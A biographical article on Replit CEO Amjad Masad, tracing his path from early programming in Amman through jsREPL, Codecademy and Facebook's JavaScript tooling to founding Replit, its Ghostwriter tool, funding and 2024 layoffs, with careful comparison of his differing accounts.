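# Amjad Masad: his career from Amman to Codecademy, Facebook and Replit

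## Learning to program in Amman and the first browser code runner, to 2011

Amjad Masad is a Jordanian-American programmer and the co-founder and chief executive of Replit, whose software agent builds and hosts applications from plain-language requests. The company grew out of a free tool that he and a few friends wrote in Jordan, which let people run code in a web browser without installing anything.

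Masad grew up in Amman, and almost everything known about his early years comes from interviews he gave from 2019 onwards. In them he consistently says that his father, a government engineer, brought home a computer in 1993. Masad thinks it was an IBM. It ran Microsoft's DOS, a text-only operating system controlled by typing commands. In Future of Coding's *52 • Amjad Masad • Replit*, a podcast interview recorded in 2019, he described watching over his father's shoulder when he was five or six, then switching the machine on at night to retype the same commands.

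Masad's accounts differ in their details. In the 2019 version, his father caught him with the computer in pieces and was furious until Masad put it back together. In Contrary Research's *Replit* (2022), the transcript of another interview, his father caught him using it and calmed down once Masad began teaching him the commands. On the LaBossiere Podcast's *#15*, his parents noticed and encouraged him. These are memories of early childhood, so the details are not very reliable.

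The age at which he began to program also varies, from seven to 14, depending on the account and on what counts as programming. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers* that by seven he was trying to make things with the computer, and that his first program taught his younger brother maths. In the longer 2019 account, that program comes several years later. He first used Logo, a teaching language in which a child's commands steer a drawing turtle around the screen, at school two or three years after the computer arrived. Then, around 1998, though he was unsure of the date, he bought a box of assorted CDs and found a tool for building programs out of blocks on one of them. He used it to make a game that showed sums with a gap, such as blank plus five equals 15, and played applause when his brother filled in 10. He got what he calls a real programming environment,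 Microsoft's Visual Basic 4, when he was 13 or 14.

During his years of programming in Visual Basic, Masad wrote software he could sell. Teenagers in Amman paid by the hour to play Counter-Strike, a team shooting game, on the local networks of internet and gaming cafés, and the staff tracked names and hours by hand. Masad's system automated this. A customer paid two dinars, and the café created a username and password with an hour of credit. The software let the customer run only Counter-Strike, and when the hour ran out, it ended the game and restarted the computer.

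He had no internet connection at home, so when he got stuck he walked to a café, searched Yahoo and burned sample code onto a CD to take home. The system took him two years. He says he finished it and first sold it at 15, which fits if he started at 13. He told Contrary Research that it made a lot of money, but did not name any customers or give figures.

### University, Yahoo and a recurring nuisance

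Masad earned a computer science degree from Princess Sumaya University for Technology in Amman in 2010. The programming courses, mostly in Java and C++, bored him, though he credits the university with forcing him to learn assembly language and computer architecture. Outside class, he found essays on Lisp, a family of programming languages, by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. He then picked up *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, the MIT textbook that teaches programming through Scheme, a small Lisp dialect. Until then, he told Future of Coding, he had mainly wanted to make applications, but this reading made him want to know how languages worked.

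He also did paid work, including cybersecurity jobs during college and a brief spell at Yahoo, according to the notes to the LaBossiere Podcast interview. In First Round Review's *The secret lever Replit pulled to scale ahead of its competition*, he said that Yahoo had bought Maktoob, an Arabic web portal with an email service, and that he joined its operation in Jordan after his degree. He gave no dates, but the job must fall between his graduation in 2010 and the end of 2011, when he joined Codecademy, an American start-up that taught programming online. Only his own word supports the Yahoo job, but the claim is unremarkable and he has been consistent about it.

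Masad found it a nuisance to set up a development environment, the set of tools a programmer uses to write, run and debug code. For a Java course, he recalled, a student had to download about a gigabyte of software and configure it. Masad didn't own a laptop, so he had to repeat the setup on each computer he used. A program that ran on his computer might also fail on a classmate's or the professor's because a component was missing there. Google Docs had recently let people open and edit shared documents from any browser. He looked for an equivalent that would run code as well as display it, but found none.

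Masad has given different dates for when this occurred to him. He told Future of Coding it was 2009, Contrary Research 2008, and The Stack Overflow Podcast, in *Multiplayer programming on mobile*, 2008 or 2009. He told First Round Review it was 2007 or 2008, but added that Google's Chrome browser had just come out, and Chrome was released in September 2008. Late 2008 or 2009 is most likely.

### A text box that ran JavaScript

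Masad set out to build a REPL, or read-evaluate-print loop, a program that reads a line of code, runs it, shows the result and waits for the next line. When a user types `1+1` and presses Enter, `2` appears underneath. Because there is no file to save or project to configure, a REPL suits beginners and anyone who wants to try out an idea. The term comes from Lisp, but Masad had already used something similar in Visual Basic, whose "immediate" window let him pause a running program and inspect or change its variables by typing.

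His first version, which took about a day, was a web page with a text box and a button. Visitors typed in some JavaScript, the language that browsers run, and clicked the button. The page ran the code with `eval`, a built-in JavaScript function that executes text as code, and showed the result in an alert window. Visitors could also save and share their programs. Masad says that his friends loved it and that it spread through the university.

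It was quick to build because every browser has a built-in engine for running JavaScript. Browsers had no such engine for Python or Ruby, so the page could not run code in either language.

The two standard solutions to that problem are compilers and interpreters. A compiler translates code from one language into another, and the machine then runs the translation. An interpreter reads the code and carries out its instructions directly. A programmer can write either one in JavaScript so that it works in a browser. Masad started writing such tools by hand.

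Scheme has a very small core, and by about 2010 he had a working Scheme interpreter that other people could use in their browsers. He put a terminal emulator around it, which imitated a command line with its prompt, typed text and printed results. The emulator became a separate library, jq-console.

Masad spent between six months and a year trying to make Python run in the browser, got as far as a program that prints "Hello World", and gave up. Python has many more rules than Scheme and a large standard library, and people expect all of it to behave exactly as it does on their own computers. Even if he had succeeded, he would still have had to do the same for Ruby and the other languages.

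### Emscripten

A research project at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had produced Emscripten, a compiler that turned programs written in languages such as C into JavaScript. The standard Python interpreter is written in C, as are those for Ruby and Lua, so Masad could use Emscripten to convert the existing Python interpreter instead of writing a new one in JavaScript.

An ordinary compiler first turned the interpreter's C code into LLVM code, a low-level intermediate form that many compilers share. Emscripten then translated the LLVM code into JavaScript and supplied substitutes for things a C program needs, such as memory and a file system. The visitor's browser downloaded the result, and its JavaScript engine ran the converted interpreter, which read the Python the visitor typed. When Ram tried the Python version, as described in *repl.it, online REPL for many languages,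 and empythoned* (2013), the opening banner listed both LLVM and Emscripten.

The team had to do the conversion only once per language, however many programs people went on to type. With little extra work, they also got the original's behaviour, including its oddities. But some things broke in the browser. Masad announced the finished site on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, under the account name amasad, as *Try Python, Ruby, Lua, Scheme, QBasic, Forth* (2011), and one visitor there began testing the Python version. A check of the processor type returned "x86-JS". The Python version could not start other programs. The makers explained that Emscripten translated code and did not emulate a whole machine, so anything that needed several processes or threads would fail.

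Typed input was harder. An interpreter written in C stops and waits for user input, but a web page that does the same freezes. The only built-in exception was the browser's pop-up prompt, which was not available in a Web Worker. The team wanted to run its interpreters in a Web Worker, a type of background thread, so that an endless loop would not lock the page. According to the documentation for Replit's *JSREPL*, the page and the worker instead passed input through a small database inside the browser in Chrome and Safari, and relayed it through the team's server in Firefox.

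The method also ruled out Haskell and Scala, which visitors had asked for. Haskell's main compiler produces machine code for Intel chips, which a browser cannot execute, and Scala needs the Java virtual machine, a separate layer of software.

In interviews with Contrary Research and Stack Overflow, Masad mistakenly describes Emscripten as an early name for WebAssembly, or Wasm. Emscripten is a compiler that produced JavaScript in 2011 and can now also produce WebAssembly, a later, compact binary format that browsers can run alongside JavaScript. The Contrary transcript also gives the name of Masad's project, jsREPL, as "Jess - Node.js Repl", a mishearing.

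### jsREPL and the people who wrote it

jsREPL was the engine, and repl.it was the website that showed it off. The documentation lists sixteen languages. Four of them come under the heading "Serious" (Scheme, Lua, Python and a trial version of Ruby), and the others range from QBasic and Forth to jokes such as LOLCODE. Emscripten accounted for Python, Ruby and Lua. For others the team reused interpreters that people had already written in JavaScript: the QBasic one was Steve Hanov's, with the graphics taken out.

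Other websites could use the engine with very little code. A site loaded jsREPL, named a language, and passed in what a visitor had typed. The developers' example is `jsrepl.eval('1+1')`. The engine returned results, printed output and errors separately, so the site could display each differently. It could also check whether a line was complete or still lacked something, such as a closing brace.

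jsREPL was open source, which means that its authors published the code for anyone to use and change under a licence. They chose the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive, which allows commercial use as long as copies keep the copyright notice. (The interpreters inside kept their own licences.) A company on another continent could build on the work without asking, or paying, the students who had made it.

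Masad had help writing jsREPL, though he often tells the story in the first person singular. He told Future of Coding that Haya Odeh, later his co-founder at Replit, helped, as did a college friend named Max. Records from 2011 suggest that Max was a full partner. On Hacker News, the makers answered questions under two accounts, amasad and max99x, and a reader asked how many hours "you two" had put in. One of them replied that they had begun experimenting in March, had worked full-time nights since August, and had spent a little over a thousand hours between them, though this "may be well off the mark". Someone with the username MaxShaw, very probably the same Max, submitted the project to the technology news site Slashdot. The code repository shows eight contributors in all.

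Going by that reply, the idea and the text box may date back to 2008, but the version people saw in the autumn of 2011 was about six months' work.

### How programmers received it

The Slashdot item *Client-side Web REPL For 15+ Languages* got a mixed reception. One reader tried QBasic, found that it rejected a simple declaration and insisted on capital letters, and called it a "total fail". Another could not see why anyone would compile code into a scripting language only for the browser to compile it again. A physics teacher, who wanted his students to run simple simulations but did not want to turn them into programmers, was waiting for someone to make a decent browser-based environment for learners.

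Readers on Hacker News responded much more warmly. Masad's post of 30 September 2011 received 390 points, the forum's measure of approval, and 78 comments. Commenters praised the speed and the published source code, and several were delighted to see QBasic again. They also reported many faults. Python and Ruby froze in the newest Firefox and crashed on an iPhone, users could not type square brackets on a Swedish keyboard, and some people behind company firewalls could not load the page. The makers replied to many of these reports, sometimes having already fixed the problem. One person had expected tutorials and was told they were planned.

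Masad remembers the project as having "exploded", and says that the inventor of JavaScript tweeted about it. The thread supports the milder claim that many programmers noticed and liked it that day, but doesn't show how many kept using it.

Masad calls jsREPL the first production application of Emscripten and the first project to put Python and Ruby in the browser, but these claims also need some care. Emscripten had already brought the game Doom to the browser, although that was more a demonstration than a product. People could also already run Python from a web page in 2011. Commenters on amasad's post compared the site with Ideone, which offered more languages but ran the code on its own servers and sent back the output. jsREPL instead ran the code on the visitor's own machine, which is why one commenter found it much faster.

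According to First Round Review (2024), the engine caught on more than the demonstration site did, because companies that taught programming online needed this component. One of them, Codecademy (2011), had found jq-console in August, before the launch. It built its first site around jq-console and had hired Masad by December.

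## Codecademy and Facebook, 2011 to 2016

Zach Sims and Ryan Bubinski, classmates at Columbia University, founded Codecademy in 2011, according to Columbia Engineering. They had entered Y Combinator, an American programme that invests in very young companies, planning to test programmers and match them with jobs, but while there they decided to teach people to code first. The Next Web (2011) reported that by October the site had hundreds of free lessons in basic JavaScript and gave out points and badges to keep learners going.

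Masad was slow to accept a job at Codecademy. In Software Engineering Daily's *Episode 903* (2019), he said he had wanted to turn repl.it into a company and had tried to raise money in Jordan, but the few venture investors there told him they only funded copies of American companies. Meanwhile, he did contract work for Codecademy, at $15 an hour according to First Round Review's *Replit's Path to Product-Market Fit* (2024). Then Sims flew to Jordan and took him to the Dead Sea. Sims kept raising the offer as Masad refused, until they signed it in the car at the airport.

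Codecademy confirmed the outline of Masad's account when it announced the hire on 1 December 2011. The founders wrote that they had interviewed hundreds of engineers, that none had stood out as much as Masad, and that they had travelled to Jordan to spend a few days with him. Masad is the only source for the details about the Dead Sea and the $15.

Masad usually credits jsREPL with bringing him and Codecademy's founders together, but the founders credited the older jq-console. Their version is probably right, because they wrote it within months of the events. jsREPL seems to have mattered slightly later. The company launched Codecademy Labs, a page for writing and sharing programs in JavaScript, Ruby and Python, on the day it announced Masad's hire, and named it as one of his first projects there. Labs ran entirely in the browser and worked offline. The company didn't name the engine in the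 announcement, but jsREPL was made to run programs in the browser like this, and Masad says Codecademy used much of what he and his friends had built.

### How a lesson checked a learner's code

A Codecademy lesson was a series of small exercises. For each one, the author wrote instructions, a test to check the learner's answer, and usually some sample code. When the learner submitted code, the site ran it, then ran the author's test on the result, and moved on to the next exercise if the test passed.

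Suppose an exercise asks for a variable called `age` with the value 30. The test could be as short as `age === 30`. It would accept `age = 15 + 15`, which would fail if the site compared the text with a model answer, but it would reject `age = "30"` because the quotation marks make the value text, not a number. Such a test works only if the learner's code runs, so the company needed a way to run code on a web page before it could teach anything.

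Codecademy's JavaScript lessons ran in the learner's browser. In early 2012 the company let anyone write lessons, in Ruby and Python as well as JavaScript. Those two languages also ran in the browser, but browser updates constantly broke them, the company's team wrote in a post that VentureBeat quoted. The team therefore rebuilt the system to run Python on Codecademy's servers. The change also made pages load faster, the company said in The Next Web's *Codecademy expands into server side languages with Python support* (2012), published that July. By then, learners had submitted more than 100 million answers.

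Python lessons used the browser-only approach for about half a year, while JavaScript lessons kept it. It isn't clear how much of the replacement Masad wrote. According to the notes to his LaBossiere Podcast interview, he was Codecademy's first employee and had some technical leadership role, along with working on the product and its infrastructure.

Masad stayed at Codecademy until October 2013. In a 2026 Platformer interview, *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, he fondly recalled success stories such as a fitness instructor who learned a little code, built an app and made $10,000 a month. But he said that coding suited people with a high tolerance for pain, and that however easy Codecademy made it, the general population still did not take it up. He concluded that people should be able to start building before they finish learning.

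That may be true, but he said it in hindsight, at a company that now sells a way to make software without writing code. Codecademy already claimed millions of users in 2012, so his complaint must be about the much larger number of people who never tried it, or who tried it and left.

### Facebook and the 15-minute wait

Masad joined Facebook in October 2013, drawn by Internet.org, its project to bring more of the world online. He expected many people to get online through cheap Android phones, and he wanted to write software for those phones. But he told Software Engineering Daily that after changing a single line of the Android app, he had to wait 15 minutes for it to recompile. Facebook's website was faster to work on, though a page could still take 30 seconds to a minute to reload after a change.

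This was miserable for someone who had spent years on REPLs. To make his own job easier, he began writing "hot reloading" tools, which swap changed code into a running program so that the programmer sees the effect without restarting it. (First Round Review places him on the Android app in this period, while AI Engineer's profile *Amjad Masad* places him on the photos product. He may well have worked on both.) Later he joined the group behind React and React Native and worked on such tools full-time.

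### React Native and its packager

React is a JavaScript library for building the visible parts of a website. React Native applies the same method to phone apps. The programmer's JavaScript runs in an engine on the phone and determines which of the phone's own buttons, lists and text boxes appear. Most changes affect only the JavaScript, so the programmer can reload it without a long recompilation.

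Masad credits his colleague Jordan Walke with inventing both. He says he himself was responsible for what a programmer sees and uses when writing JavaScript for React Native, including the command-line tool and a program called the packager.

The packager is a bundler, a tool that joins many source files into the few files that an application loads. Programmers split an app into hundreds of small files, each listing the others it depends on. A bundler starts at the app's first file and follows these dependencies until it has a complete map. It translates each file if necessary and writes everything out so that the pieces can still refer to one another. It also has to be quick during development, so when a programmer edits one file, a good bundler processes that file again and reuses its earlier work on the rest.

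Facebook later renamed the packager Metro. Masad told Contrary Research that he "worked on what became the Metro Bundler", which is more modest than his 2019 claim to have been responsible for it. Both can be true, because one person can be responsible for a tool that several people write. According to First Round Review, he wrote much of React Native's JavaScript infrastructure. These accounts all seem to come from Masad himself, but they are specific and fit his earlier and later work.

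His team measured its work by "time to Hello World", the time a newcomer needs to get a first message on the screen, and tried to keep it under five minutes. He recalled that when Facebook released React Native, people could create an app and open it in a simulated phone by pasting in three lines of commands, and some were so pleased that they tweeted the commands.

### Babel

JavaScript gains new features every year, but many people use browsers too old to understand them. Babel lets programmers write the new form anyway and translates it into an older one. For example, a programmer might write this function, which doubles a number, in the 2015 version of the language:

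```
const twice = n => n * 2;
```

Babel turns it into something like this, which an older browser can run:

```
var twice = function (n) { return n * 2; };
```

To do this, Babel first turns the code into a tree, in which the function is one branch and the multiplication is a smaller branch inside it. Small programs called plugins then replace particular kinds of branch, and Babel converts the altered tree back into text. This is much safer than searching and replacing text, which could also change a `=>` inside quotation marks, where it doesn't define a function.

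Sebastian McKenzie created the tool in September 2014, partly to teach himself how programming languages work, according to Babel's *The State of Babel* (2016). He called it 6to5 because it turned the sixth edition of the JavaScript standard into the fifth. Its developers renamed it Babel in February 2015, in Babel's *Not Born to Die* (2015), when they decided to let other programmers build their own tools on it. McKenzie joined Facebook in July 2015 and developed Babel 6 on company time. That version split the compiler into separate plugins.

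Masad contributed a good deal to Babel, though he didn't invent it. One of its maintainers said on Changelog's *Request For Commits* that he "was a big part of Babel while he was at Facebook". This is better evidence than the biographies, because the speaker had worked on the same code and had no reason to flatter him. By December 2016, the project's history listed Masad and McKenzie among four inactive members whom others could still consult. Programmers were then downloading Babel's core more than five million times a month.

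### Jest and the JavaScript infrastructure team

Jest runs automated tests, which are short pieces of code that check other code. A test of the function above might be `expect(twice(4)).toBe(8)`. Jest finds all the tests in a project, runs them and reports any that fail, so a programmer who changes one part of an app soon learns whether the change broke another part. Codecademy's exercises worked in much the same way, but they checked a learner's answer instead of an employee's code.

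Masad told Contrary Research that he worked on Jest, and he told Software Engineering Daily that his team maintained it along with Babel. The accounts of his career do not identify Jest's creator or any particular feature that Masad added.

This was the JavaScript infrastructure team, which looked after the tools that Facebook's other JavaScript programmers depended on. Masad says he started it, but the LaBossiere notes describe him as a technical lead on a team that he "helped start".

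Other accounts give him more credit. Masad told First Round Review that his team "ended up being responsible for building Jest, Babel, and Yarn". ASU+GSV Summit's conference profile, *Amjad Masad*, describes him as overseeing the team and "building some of the world's most popular open-source developer tools". Readers could easily conclude that he invented them. The claim that his team built Babel is partly fair, since Facebook paid for the work on version 6, but the tool existed before McKenzie arrived. McKenzie also created Yarn, which downloads and tracks the published code that a project relies on, according to The Undefined's *The Future of JavaScript Tooling with Sebastian McKenzie* (2019). Facebook released Yarn in October 2016, about six months after Masad left.

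In Masad's telling, the company wanted to wind the team down, which was one reason he resigned in April 2016.

### The code-shrinking compiler

Masad has the clearest claim to a less famous tool, a compiler he was writing just before he left. It was a minifier, which makes a program smaller without changing what it does, so that a web page loads faster. It removes comments and spaces, shortens variable names, and does arithmetic in advance where it can, so that `2 * 3` becomes `6`. It can safely rename a variable used only inside one function, but renaming one that other files use might break them.

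The existing minifiers, such as Uglify, could not read the newest JavaScript. Programmers had to translate their code into the older form first, which often made it longer, and then shrink the result. Masad built his minifier from Babel plugins, so it could understand the new features and leave them in place. Babel's developers gave this example:

```
class Mangler {
  constructor(program) {
    this.program = program;
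  }
}
new Mangler();
```

The minifier reduced it to one line:

```
class a{constructor(b){this.program=b}}new a;
```

The developers released the tool that August as Babili, later renamed babel-minify. In the release post, Babel's *Babili* (2016), they thanked Masad "for starting this project" and said he had been working on it for some time. They also thanked Facebook for letting them publish it, and McKenzie, without whose compiler it could not have existed. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 7 April 2016, the month Masad left, which fits his account closely.

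It was not a great success as a product. Its developers admitted that at release it was slower than Uglify and produced larger files. In tests Babel later published on four popular JavaScript libraries, its output was within 3% of Uglify's in size, but it took about 1.2 to 2.5 times as long. Those tests used only older-style JavaScript, so they did not measure its main advantage. The developers still label it experimental and advise against using it on live websites.

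The work mattered to Masad mostly because it gave him an idea. Writing a minifier means thinking of every pattern that could be shorter and writing a rule for each, along with the exceptions. He found this tedious and told Contrary Research that it seemed possible to "learn algorithms just from the output". Each run of a minifier yields a pair of programs, the original and a shorter one that does the same thing. A machine-learning system might learn the rules from enough of these pairs.

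He connected this with *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), in which Abram Hindle and colleagues showed that the code people write is repetitive and predictable, much like ordinary language, so statistical methods developed for English might also work on programs. Shrinking code would be a hard test for these methods, because the shortened program must behave exactly like the original. Masad did not build such a system at Facebook. He gave this account in December 2022, when Replit was already selling an AI coding assistant, so he may remember the idea as clearer than it was in 2016.

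## Founding Replit and the years before its coding agent, 2016 to mid-2024

Repl.it already had about 100,000 users when Masad left Facebook in April 2016. He had neglected the site since 2011 and parts of it no longer worked, but about 10,000 people had kept using it. According to a 2025 profile by Contrary Research, an investor in Replit, he returned to the project in 2015, when he began working on it with the designer Haya Odeh and his brother, Faris Masad. The three founded the company in 2016.

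Some lists of the founders have also included Max Shawabkeh. Contrary identifies him as the classmate who helped Masad build the first repl.it, so he is almost certainly the Max who answered questions on Hacker News in 2011. Whoever listed him was probably thinking of the website, not the company.

### From the browser to the server

The new company kept the old name but replaced jsREPL, the engine that ran programs in the browser. jsREPL required the browser to download tens of megabytes of JavaScript first, and cheap phones crashed. Masad told First Round Review that this was a "non-starter" for someone in Africa using a Chromebook, a basic laptop built around a web browser. He rewrote the project to run programs on Replit's servers, as Codecademy had done for Python in 2012, although several competitors were relying on the browser.

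A visitor opened the page for a language such as Python, typed a program and ran it. The browser sent the code to a server, which ran it and sent back the output. Each program ran in an isolated environment so that a faulty one could not damage another user's. Masad told Software Engineering Daily that many users thought the code was running on their own computers.

The server also handled much of the setup that had annoyed him at university. Suppose a beginner finds a short Python program online that uses Flask, a popular toolkit for making websites. To run it on their own computer, they need the right version of Python and a tool for installing Flask, and they may have to install that tool first. Replit's software detected that the program needed Flask and installed it.

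Since the program was already on a server, Replit could give it a web address and let other people use it. This worked even for programs that only printed text, so a child could write a text adventure and send a friend the link. People could also edit the same project at the same time, as in Google Docs.

In 2018 Masad watched a better-funded rival, Glitch, commit to JavaScript, and he decided to support as many programming languages as possible rather than bet on one. He told First Round Review that the decision was "agonizing" because the usual advice to start-ups is to do one thing well. Python then became much more popular in introductory courses, which helped Replit a great deal. By June 2020 Replit offered 38 languages.

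But Replit now had to pay for the servers that ran every user's programs, and most users were students and teenagers who paid nothing.

### Y Combinator, schools and a refused offer

Investors told Masad and Odeh that this was not a sustainable business. Christina Cacioppo, the founder of the security company Vanta, wrote their first cheque. Roy Bahat of the investment fund Bloomberg Beta, whom Masad knew from his time at Codecademy, then invested $600,000.

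Y Combinator rejected them three times without an interview, twice in 2016 and once in 2017. Contrary and First Round Review both give this number, though both probably got it from Masad. Meanwhile, Masad was writing about Replit's engineering problems every couple of weeks, and the posts did well on Hacker News. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, noticed them. Masad had read Graham's essays on Lisp as a student, and Graham had once wanted to build something like Replit.

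Sam Altman, then Y Combinator's president, contacted Masad on Twitter, and Graham encouraged him to apply again. By then Replit had had its first profitable month, and the founders were unsure about giving up the 7% of the company that Y Combinator normally took. They agreed on condition that Graham would be available to them. Masad was tired of making application videos, so he submitted the music video for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", a common internet prank. One of the interviewers, Michael Seibel, shouted at them about it, and they left thinking they had failed again, but Y Combinator accepted them for its winter 2018 programme.

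That October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $4.5 million investment in Replit. The company raised another round in early 2020 and $20 million more in February 2021.

Replit's first real revenue came from education. Many students had found the site through their teachers, and it suited schools that used Chromebooks. Masad sold to this market reluctantly, because he wanted the product to be available to everyone. He told First Round Review that these sales brought in a "significant amount" of money but gave no figure. Because of the growth, he was also always on call in case the service broke.

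Masad turned down an offer to buy Replit while the company was still tiny. He told Sequoia Capital that it had about six people and that the numbers "thrown around" were between $500 million and $1 billion. He did not name the bidder, though some accounts say it was GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. By April 2026, Andreessen Horowitz's *Replit’s CEO on Vibe Coding, Wealth Building* (2026), an introduction to another interview, described it simply as a $1 billion offer. His account to Sequoia sounds more like talks about a price than a firm bid.

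Masad said that selling would have been "the absolute rational thing to do". But he had dreamed of Silicon Valley for years, did not want to let down investors such as Graham and Marc Andreessen, and thought that if he sold he would become just another rich man making small investments. No public documents support the story. The price would have been extraordinary for a company of six people, even one with millions of users.

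### The dispute with a former intern

In the summer of 2019, an intern named Radon Rosborough rebuilt Replit's system for installing packages, the ready-made code that programs depend on. Masad praised the system on a podcast that September, but less than two years later he threatened to sue Rosborough.

Rosborough gave his account in June 2021, in *How Replit used legal threats to kill my open-source project*. A year earlier, after graduating, he had built Riju, a free website for running code in as many languages as possible. He had a working version after about a day and eventually supported 216 languages, many of them obscure. When Replit emailed him about a new feature, he replied with a link to Riju in case the company wanted to borrow anything from it.

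Masad's first reply was friendly, but half an hour later he accused Rosborough of copying Replit's internal design decisions and behaving unethically. Rosborough asked for details and got none. Masad wrote that he would bring in lawyers on Monday if the site was still up, and that Replit now had "a lot of money to pay for top lawyers". Rosborough took Riju down, apologised and asked for a phone call. When several more emails failed to resolve the dispute, he published the correspondence.

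He argued that Riju was no more like Replit than a dozen other sites were, and that Replit had already published every idea he used, sometimes in blog posts the company had asked him to write. Riju was also hardly a competitor, since it had no accounts and no way to save work, anyone could crash it with a single malicious program, and it had received 38 visits in February, about half of them probably his own.

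Masad replied on Hacker News, where he still posted as amasad. He wrote that copying a former employer's product became unethical past a certain point, and that anyone who knew Replit's architecture would see that Riju had passed it. He said Riju shared "even unique, invisible aspects" of Replit that he considered flaws, which he took as proof of copying.

It is a reasonable test in principle, since two people who solve a problem separately are unlikely to make the same odd mistakes. But Masad never said publicly what the flaws were. One commenter pointed out that engineers naturally reuse methods they learned in earlier jobs, and another offered to pay Rosborough's legal fees. A third told Masad that the main problem was his behavior, because his funded company had threatened a recent graduate before explaining its concerns. Masad called this "really good feedback".

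Masad apologised on Hacker News the same day and then phoned Rosborough. On the call he apologised for the legal threats but maintained that Riju was an unethical clone. They did not resolve that disagreement, but Masad promised in writing that the project could return, and Rosborough put it back online. Rosborough was not very impressed with the apology and said that Masad still would not name a single thing copied from Replit.

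Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether Riju copied Replit. Either way, the threats were plainly excessive, because Riju was small and its author had shown it to Replit himself.

### Language models and Ghostwriter

Masad's interest in using machine learning to write code went back to *On the Naturalness of Software*, the 2012 paper he connected with his code-shrinking compiler at Facebook. The paper used an n-gram model, a simple language model that predicts text by counting how often each piece follows the few pieces before it. If `range` usually follows `for i in` in the programs it has counted, the model suggests `range` when a programmer types `for i in`. Masad told Sequoia Capital that the model did worse on its own than the suggestions in an ordinary development environment, but that the two together did better than the development environment alone.

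In an early pitch to investors, Masad said Replit would first build a place to write code together, then use what it learned from its users to train models that made coding easier, and finally help people earn money from software. He told Sequoia Capital that he made the pitch in 2015, but First Round Review dates it to 2018, after Replit went through Y Combinator. The later date is more likely, because he calls it the deck for the seed round, which Andreessen Horowitz led in October 2018.

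The models that made this practical came from OpenAI. GPT-2, released in 2019, was a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, it repeatedly predicted the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusted the numbers to make the right answer more likely. Such a model can use far more of the preceding text than an n-gram model can. It can also continue a program as readily as an essay if its training text included code.

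Masad saw that GPT-2 could write some code, but his team found it too hard to work with and released nothing built on it. GPT-3, released in 2020, could write code from a short description. Masad told Contrary Research in December 2022 that 2020 was when "the future of software changed forever". Replit used GPT-3 for a feature that explained code in plain English, but the model was too slow and expensive to suggest code as users typed.

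For that, the company used CodeGen, a smaller model that Salesforce researchers had trained on code and published. Replit released its first completion tool based on CodeGen in June 2022 and made the finished product, Ghostwriter, available to all users that October. When a programmer began a line, Ghostwriter suggested how to continue it. It could also write new code on request and rewrite or explain existing code.

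CodeGen was slow too. Masad said a full completion took more than 10 seconds at first. A small team used C++, a fast programming language, to rewrite the software that ran the model, and made it handle several users' requests at once. They also added streaming, which shows each part of the answer as soon as it is ready. He said the median time fell to 350 milliseconds, and the work took eight weeks from finding the model to putting it into service.

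The two times aren't directly comparable, because the 10 seconds was for a full completion and the 350 milliseconds was for the first line. Streaming gets the first line to the user sooner without making the model any faster, so Ghostwriter's real speed-up was smaller than the almost 30-fold difference between these figures, by an unknown amount. The first line is still worth measuring, because it is what a programmer waits for.

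Ghostwriter then had about 5,000 weekly users and ran on three GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Masad gave this as one reason for not simply paying OpenAI, since Replit was good at running cheap computers at scale. His "honest answer" was that the company had a "disease" of wanting to build everything itself. Replit still used OpenAI's models for features where people could wait 30 seconds.

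Replit grew from around 10 million users in December 2021 to 20 million in February 2023. First Round Review credits Ghostwriter with the doubling, but most of the new users must have come for something else. The count starts six months before Ghostwriter's first version came out, and near the end of the period only 5,000 people a week were using it.

Masad also predicted in that December 2022 interview that everyone would be able to generate software by the end of the decade. For example, people would ask a chatbot to collect their LinkedIn contacts and write each of them an email, and it would write and run the code. But according to Albergotti (2025), in *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs*, he had said at one point that a working agent might not be possible this decade. Replit launched an agent in September 2024.

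### A billion-dollar valuation and very little revenue

Investors liked the combination of AI and millions of users. In April 2023 Andreessen Horowitz led a round that, according to PrivacyTools, raised $97.4 million and valued Replit at $1.16 billion including the new money. On those terms the investors got about 8% of the company. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports $80 million raised at a $1.1 billion valuation for what must be the same round.

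In *Replit at $70M ARR*, an analysis for Sacra, Asplund estimated Replit's annualised revenue at $2.7 million in April 2024, or about $225,000 a month. The 2023 valuation was about 430 times that annualised figure. The estimate comes from outside the company, but even if it is too low by half, Replit was not earning enough to pay its staff.

In late 2023 Replit gave up its education product, its first real source of income. It had also been training its own code models and had published one with three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The model was small compared with the largest ones of the time, but training it was still expensive for a company with so little revenue.

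Replit moved from San Francisco to Foster City, a planned suburb to the south, in April 2024. *AI firm Replit leaves S.F. for Foster City* (Vaziri, 2024) reported that Masad's reasons for leaving were "crime, dysfunction, etc". He and Odeh had first incorporated the company in Foster City, and he praised the city as quiet and "relatively affordable", though Vaziri noted that rents there were nearly 10% higher than in San Francisco.

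In mid-May, Masad laid off 30 people, telling staff in an email that the cuts were necessary for the company's long-term success. Orosz (2024) reported in *The Pulse #94*, a software industry newsletter, that Replit was also turning from hobbyists to large companies. He thought this made sense because AI was expensive to run and consumers were unlikely to pay much for it. The head of one growing company had told Orosz that he used Replit for quick prototypes but could not give it to his staff because it lacked the features a large business needs. Masad later told Sequoia Capital that he had wanted to reduce spending and stop work on "random things" so the company could concentrate on an agent.

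Reports seem to conflict on the size of the cut. SiliconANGLE's *Cloud developer tools startup Replit lays off 20% of its workforce* (2024) said the 30 people were just under a fifth of the workforce, so Replit had a little over 150 employees before the cut. VentureBeat's *Replit cuts staff by 30 amid aggressive AI push in software development* estimated about 180 employees from LinkedIn profiles, which are often out of date. But Albergotti wrote in January 2025 that headcount had fallen by half, to about 65.

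Both can be true, because they cover different periods. The May layoff removed 30 people and left roughly 120. For the total to reach 65 by January, another 55 or so must have left, or about 35 if Albergotti's "half" means that Replit started with 130. It isn't clear how many of them resigned and how many the company dismissed. Masad has said that 20% to 30% of new employees leave or lose their jobs within a few months, so some of the decline may have been ordinary turnover, with Replit choosing not to replace the people who left.

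## Replit's coding agent and Masad as chief executive, September 2024 to December 2026

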